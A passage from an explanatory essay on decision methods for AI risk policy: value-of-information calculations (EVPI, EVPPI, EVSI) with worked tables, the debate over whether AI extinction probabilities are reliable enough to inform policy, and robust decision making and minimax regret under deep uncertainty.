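The conclusion also depends on the weights. For efficiency, Tadepalli combined four estimates of yearly growth: 1.17, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09, on a logarithmic scale where 0.69 means doubling every year. Half the weight went to the first, because it measures the most relevant kind of efficiency, and a sixth to each of the others. The weighted average is 0.92. Dividing it by the 0.86 growth rate of research staff gives a ratio of 1.07, just above the threshold. With equal weights, the average would be 0.79 and the ratio 0.92, just below the threshold.

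The simulation also understates how much the four sources disagree. Tadepalli averaged the widths of their ranges, which is much like averaging experts' quantiles, and got a 95% range of 0.42 to 2.02. One of the four estimates, 0.09, is far below that range. If the simulation had instead picked one source at random for each draw, using the same weights, about a sixth of the draws would have used the low estimate, and efficiency would have grown too slowly in nearly all of those draws.

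## Which guess is worth improving, and when is a number not worth using?

A sensitivity analysis can show that a choice depends on a guess, but not how much a government should pay to improve that guess. The value of information is the expected gain from learning the true value of an uncertain input before choosing a policy. It is measured in the same units as the policies' benefits, so a funder can compare it with the price of a study.

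### What would the truth be worth?

Take the strict policy A and the light policy B again. Suppose A's relative reduction is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, and the government knows everything else. These are the yearly net benefits:

| | A removes 10% | A removes 50% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | −$180 million | +$300 million | +$60 million |
| Policy B | +$80 million | +$80 million | +$80 million |
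| **Better policy** | **+$80 million** | **+$300 million** | **+$190 million** |

A government that has to choose now should choose B, which yields $80 million. If it could learn A's true reduction first, it would choose B in one case and A in the other, and gain $190 million on average. The information is therefore worth at most the difference, $110 million, for each year the choice stands.

This is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI):

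**EVPI = E[max NB] − max E[NB]**

where NB is an option's net benefit, max picks the best option, and E is the average over the uncertain inputs. In the first term the government learns the inputs and then picks an option. In the second it picks the option with the best average.

Most models have several uncertain inputs, and a study usually measures only one or two of them. The version for a single input X is the expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI):

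**EVPPI = E[max E(NB | X)] − max E[NB]**

For each possible value of an input X, the modeller averages each option's net benefit over the other inputs and picks the option with the highest average. The modeller then averages those highest averages over X. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) describes the result as the most that further research on X could be expected to gain.

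This example uses the three-value distributions from the earlier simulation. If the government learned that the yearly risk was 0.2%, it would adopt neither policy and gain nothing. At 1% it would choose B and gain $80 million, and at 3% it would choose A and gain $780 million. The average of these gains, weighted by their probabilities (25%, 65% and 10%), is $130 million, which is $50 million more than the expected gain from choosing B now.

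| What the government learns | Value per year |
|---|---|
| A's reduction | $85 million |
| Yearly risk | $50 million |
| A's compliance | $25 million |
| A's reduction and compliance | $96 million |
| All three | $130 million |

The values can't simply be added together. A pilot of policy A would probably measure both its reduction and its compliance, and learning both is worth $96 million, less than the $110 million sum of their separate values.

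This ranking also differs from the ranking by variance. The risk was the largest source of uncertainty about A's net benefit, but learning A's reduction is worth more than learning the risk. Compliance explained only 4% of the variance, yet learning it is worth $25 million a year because a high value would be enough to switch the choice to A.

In a large model, running a separate simulation for every value of X can take too long. Jackson and colleagues explain a shortcut that needs only one simulation. For each option, the modeller fits a curve that predicts the net benefit from X alone. For each draw in the simulation, the modeller takes the highest predicted net benefit among the options. The modeller then averages these values and subtracts the average net benefit of the option that is best on current information.

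### Very uncertain and not worth studying

Information has value only if it could change the decision. Suppose both policies cost $300 million, as in an earlier variant of the example, and a court has ordered the government to adopt one of them. A is better than B at every level of risk, so a perfect study of the risk would be worth nothing, even though A's net benefit ranges from −$228 million to +$780 million depending on the risk.

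Jackson and colleagues give an example from public health. In their model, halving transport's emissions of fine particles would prevent an average of 375 strokes a year, with a 95% range of 120 to 800. The government will adopt a policy to do this only if it expects to prevent more than 500 strokes a year. On current evidence it would reject the policy, so a study that lowered the estimate to 200 would not change its decision. If the true number was 600 and a study showed this, the government would adopt the policy and prevent 100 more strokes a year than the 500 needed to justify the cost.

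Overconfident experts can make research look less valuable than it is. If they had said that A's reduction was equally likely to be 25% or 35%, A would net either $0 or $120 million. The average would still be $60 million, but learning the actual reduction would be worth $20 million instead of $110 million. A funder deciding whether to pay for a study should therefore also calculate its value using wider ranges than the experts gave, especially if the first estimate of that value is close to the study's cost.

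### Studies that can be wrong

Real studies can be wrong. Suppose a pilot's result is that A removes either 10% or 50% of the risk, and each result is right 80% of the time. If the result is 50%, A's expected net benefit is 0.8 × $300 million − 0.2 × $180 million, or $204 million, so the government chooses A. If it is 10%, A would lose $84 million on average, so the government chooses B, which gains $80 million. The two results are equally likely, so the average gain with the pilot is $142 million a year. That is $62 million more than choosing B without a pilot, and this difference is called the pilot's expected value of sample information (EVSI).

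| How often the pilot is right | Value per year |
|---|---|
| 54% or less | $0 |
| 60% | $14 million |
| 70% | $38 million |
| 80% | $62 million |
| 90% | $86 million |
| 100% | $110 million |

A pilot that is right 54% of the time provides a little evidence, but even a favourable result would leave A's expected value below B's. Subtracting a study's cost from its expected value of sample information (EVSI) gives the expected net benefit of sampling. If the choice lasts only a year and the pilot costs $50 million, the pilot is worth running at 80% accuracy but not at 70%.

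Delay also reduces a pilot's value. Suppose the choice lasts ten years and the pilot takes two. If the government can adopt B in the meantime and switch freely later, the 80% pilot gains $62 million in each of the remaining eight years, or $496 million before subtracting the pilot's cost. If no policy is in force while the pilot runs, the government gives up $160 million and the gain falls to $336 million.

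For AI policy, ten years may be far too long. If changes in the technology mean the choice lasts only three years in total, the pilot's results can be used for only one year. Waiting for them with no policy in force would then lose $98 million, even if the pilot were free.

### The case against giving a number at all

All of these calculations need a probability for every uncertain input. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They see only three ways to justify such an estimate to a sceptic, and argue that all three fail.

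Insurers use past car accidents to estimate the risk of new ones, but a forecaster can learn very little from past animal extinctions and industrial revolutions about whether people will lose control of a superintelligent AI.

A forecaster could instead use a theory, but nobody has a theory of AI development and government equivalent to the one astronomers have for asteroid impacts. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic impact because they have observed thousands of small ones, and because physics relates the size of asteroids to how often they hit and how much damage they do.

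That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, backed by a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such records are almost no evidence of skill with very small probabilities. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never says less than 1%. The second would call a one-in-a-million risk 1%, an overestimate by a factor of 10,000. Yet showing with 95% confidence that the first was better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score, and a trillion with a quadratic one.

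The forecasts differ widely. In a months-long tournament that began in 2022, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that people who are frightened of AI are more likely to study its risks, which would raise the average estimate.

Their objection is partly about political legitimacy. A government that restricts AI burdens companies and the public, and it owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept. A percentage looks like the output of a tested method, so policymakers may give it more weight than they would give the guess behind it.

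### Does the objection apply to effect sizes?

Researchers have much better evidence for some effect sizes than for others. They can plant flaws in an AI model and count how many an auditor finds. They can compare a proposed security rule with older rules whose effects have been measured, although the comparison may be poor. They have neither a direct test nor a comparable case for estimating the percentage by which an audit law would reduce the risk of extinction.

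Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of things that people can later observe, such as AI's performance on realistic tasks or its effects on jobs, because forecasters can build up a relevant track record on such questions. The same reasoning supports asking experts to predict trial results, as the Social Science Prediction Platform does.

Even a well-supported relative reduction isn't enough to calculate a policy's benefit if nobody can defend the baseline risk. If plausible baselines run from 0.01% to 10%, the benefit of removing a quarter of the risk varies by a factor of 1,000. A modeller can still use relative reductions to compare two equally expensive policies that address the same risk.

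The baseline may also be hard to define. One reader of the essay pointed out that companies try to make their AI systems controllable as part of building a useful product. Someone forecasting what would happen "without mitigation" would therefore have to imagine AI developers who don't try to make their systems controllable. Asking about one specified law avoids much of this problem, because the baseline is then whatever companies would do without that law.

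Reciprocal scoring is one possible way to judge forecasts that nobody can check. It rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. Researchers tested it on the effects of Covid-19 policies and found that it produced forecasts as good as those from traditional scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this result, but argue that the method doesn't help when forecasters have no evidence to draw on. They also note that forecasters could start from the published medians of earlier tournaments, so later agreement might only reflect anchoring.

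### Replies to the objection

The decision depends on a probability even if nobody states one. With the example's other numbers, B covers its cost if the yearly risk is above 0.56%, and A does if it is above 0.83%. A government that wants the highest expected benefit and adopts neither is acting as if the risk were below 0.56%. If it states its estimate of the risk, critics can challenge that estimate.

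This reply is weaker than it looks, because the decision implies only a range of probabilities. The government doesn't need to choose between 0.1% and 0.01%, and publishing either as an estimate would be misleading. The reply also doesn't provide the justification demanded, since a government acting on an implied probability of 0.5% still has to explain why it isn't 2%.

Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* argues that numbers are clearer than words. "Unlikely" could mean a 5% chance or a 25% chance, and people might want to act differently on each. The essay also argues that giving a probability is not a claim to expertise. For example, you would give heads a 50% chance for both a fair coin and a coin biased in an unknown direction, even though you know much more about the fair coin. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports a number can ask.

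A policy modeller has to ask experts how uncertain they are. Experts who are certain that policy A removes 30% of the risk would give the same average as experts who think 10% and 50% are equally likely. But learning the true figure is worth nothing on the first view and $110 million a year on the second.

Researchers can also check stated numbers. Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain than You Think* analysed more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, but two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. Nobody could have measured that improvement if the officials had used phrases they could reinterpret afterwards. But this reply works best for questions whose answers become known within a few years, and Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of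 that kind.

In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested whether numbers give guesses false authority, using experiments with 407 national security officials and about 3,000 members of the public. Participants read about decisions such as whether to attempt a hostage rescue, with the probabilities given either in words or as percentages. If numbers create an illusion of rigour, people who see them might be keener to act and less interested in gathering information.

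The opposite happened in a group of 199 officials who considered a hostage rescue. On a seven-point scale, their support for acting averaged 4.5 with numbers and 5.3 with words. Support for waiting for more information averaged 4.1 with numbers and 3.1 with words. The public was also more cautious with numbers. In the other group, of 208 officials, numbers made no clear difference to support for action across all the scenarios.

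The same researchers found that using numbers worsened participants' overconfidence when they had to judge probabilities themselves, particularly among those who judged badly to begin with. So a policymaker may treat a percentage with suitable caution, but the percentage may be too extreme. The hostage scenarios used probabilities such as 50%, 65% and 80%, so they are weak evidence about how people would react to a 1% chance of extinction.

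### Choosing without an agreed distribution

A modeller who picks one distribution when experts can't agree on probabilities risks "incredible certitude". Dominitz and Manski (2025) use this term in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* for conclusions that rest on strong assumptions without a credible basis. They include some Bayesian analyses, because a researcher can state a precise distribution over assumptions and still have little reason to choose it.

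Reporting a break-even value, such as the 31.7% reduction above which A beats B, doesn't require a distribution. It clarifies that the disagreement is over whether the reduction exceeds 31.7%, but it can't settle that disagreement when 10% and 50% are both plausible.

Other methods test each option in many possible futures. Suppose the yearly risk could be 0.2%, 1% or 3%, and A's reduction could be 10% or 50%. Compliance stays at 60%, and nobody will say how likely each combination is.

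| Yearly risk | A's reduction | Neither | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 10% | $0 | −$276 million | −$64 million |
| 0.2% | 50% | $0 | −$180 million | −$64 million |
| 1% | 10% | $0 | −$180 million | +$80 million |
| 1% | 50% | $0 | +$300 million | +$80 million |
| 3% | 10% | $0 | +$60 million | +$440 million |
| 3% | 50% | $0 | +$1,500 million | +$440 million |

No option is best in every row. A very cautious government could choose the option with the best worst case, a rule called maximin. It would then adopt neither policy, because that can't lose money in this table, but it would give up at least $440 million if the risk is 3%.

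### Doing acceptably in most futures

Robust decision making is a method for finding options that do reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of futures. Robert Lempert and colleagues developed it at RAND, an American research organisation, around 2000. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) argues that relying on predictions can undermine trust when even experts are sure to be surprised. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) proposes using the method for AI, where people may otherwise fail to agree on assumptions, or may make plans that work in only one future.

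*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early application to climate policy. The analysts compared carbon taxes, subsidies for cleaner technology, and a combination of the two. They used a model of many individual energy users to generate 1,611 plausible futures, then identified the five inputs that mattered most to the choice of policy. In each future, they measured how far each policy fell short of the best one. The combination could do better than taxes alone if users had different preferences and the new technologies either got cheaper as more people adopted them or were easier to judge after use.

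In the security example, a government could call an option acceptable in a given row if it comes within $250 million of the best option in that row. B passes in five of the six rows, while A and doing nothing each pass in three. B fails only if the risk is 3% and A removes half of it. The government would then look for a plan that covers this case, such as adopting B now, running a pilot of A, and switching if the pilot succeeds and attacks become more common.

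The result depends on what counts as acceptable. If the government allows a shortfall of $400 million, A passes in all six rows and B still passes in five. The government should therefore base the limit on something it cares about, such as a budget, and set it before seeing the results.

Counting the futures in which an option passes can also bring back probabilities that nobody has defended. With a limit of $50 million, each of the three options passes in two rows. If the modeller adds a yearly risk of 0.1% to the table, again with both values for A's reduction, doing nothing passes in four of the eight rows and the others still pass in two. The modeller has no new evidence, but low risks now make up more of the table. Mogensen and Thorstad raise the general worry that a measure of robustness may implicitly be a probability measure, though they think there may be an answer to it.

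### Minimising the largest regret

Regret is the difference between what an option yields in a given future and what the best option would have yielded there. The minimax regret rule finds each option's largest regret and chooses the option for which it is smallest:

**choose the option c that minimises max over s of [best NB in s − NB of c in s]**

where s is a possible future. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested this approach in 1951 because he thought maximin was too pessimistic. If the risk is known to be 1%, the regrets are:

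| | A removes 10% | A removes 50% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $80 million | $300 million | $300 million |
| Policy A | $260 million | $0 | $260 million |
| Policy B | $0 | $220 million | **$220 million** |

B is the best option under this rule. But across all six futures in the larger table, the maximum regret is $1,500 million for doing nothing, $380 million for A and $1,060 million for B, so A is best. Without the row where the risk is 3% and A removes half of it, B would again have the smallest maximum regret, at $220 million.

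Dominitz and Manski make the general point that the chosen action can vary markedly with the set of futures the analyst considers possible, and that leaving out a realistic future can be as bad a mistake as including an absurd one. A government using minimax regret therefore still has to judge which futures are plausible, because an extreme future gets full weight once it is included, however unlikely it is.

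One compromise is to use probabilities where there is some basis for them and regret for the disagreements that remain. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) does this for climate policy by averaging over the uncertain inputs within each of 100 model structures, then choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret across them.

A modeller could treat experts who disagree in the same way. In the earlier example, expert H thought attacks were unlikely but easy to prevent, and expert J thought they were likely but hard to prevent:

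| | Regret if H is right | Regret if J is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $188 million | $188 million |
| Policy A | $12 million | $296 million | $296 million |
| Policy B | $28 million | $0 | **$28 million** |

Choosing B costs $28 million if H is right, while doing nothing costs $188 million if J is right. B also has the higher expected benefit unless the government is at least 87% sure that H is right, so the government can make this choice without agreeing on how much to trust each expert.
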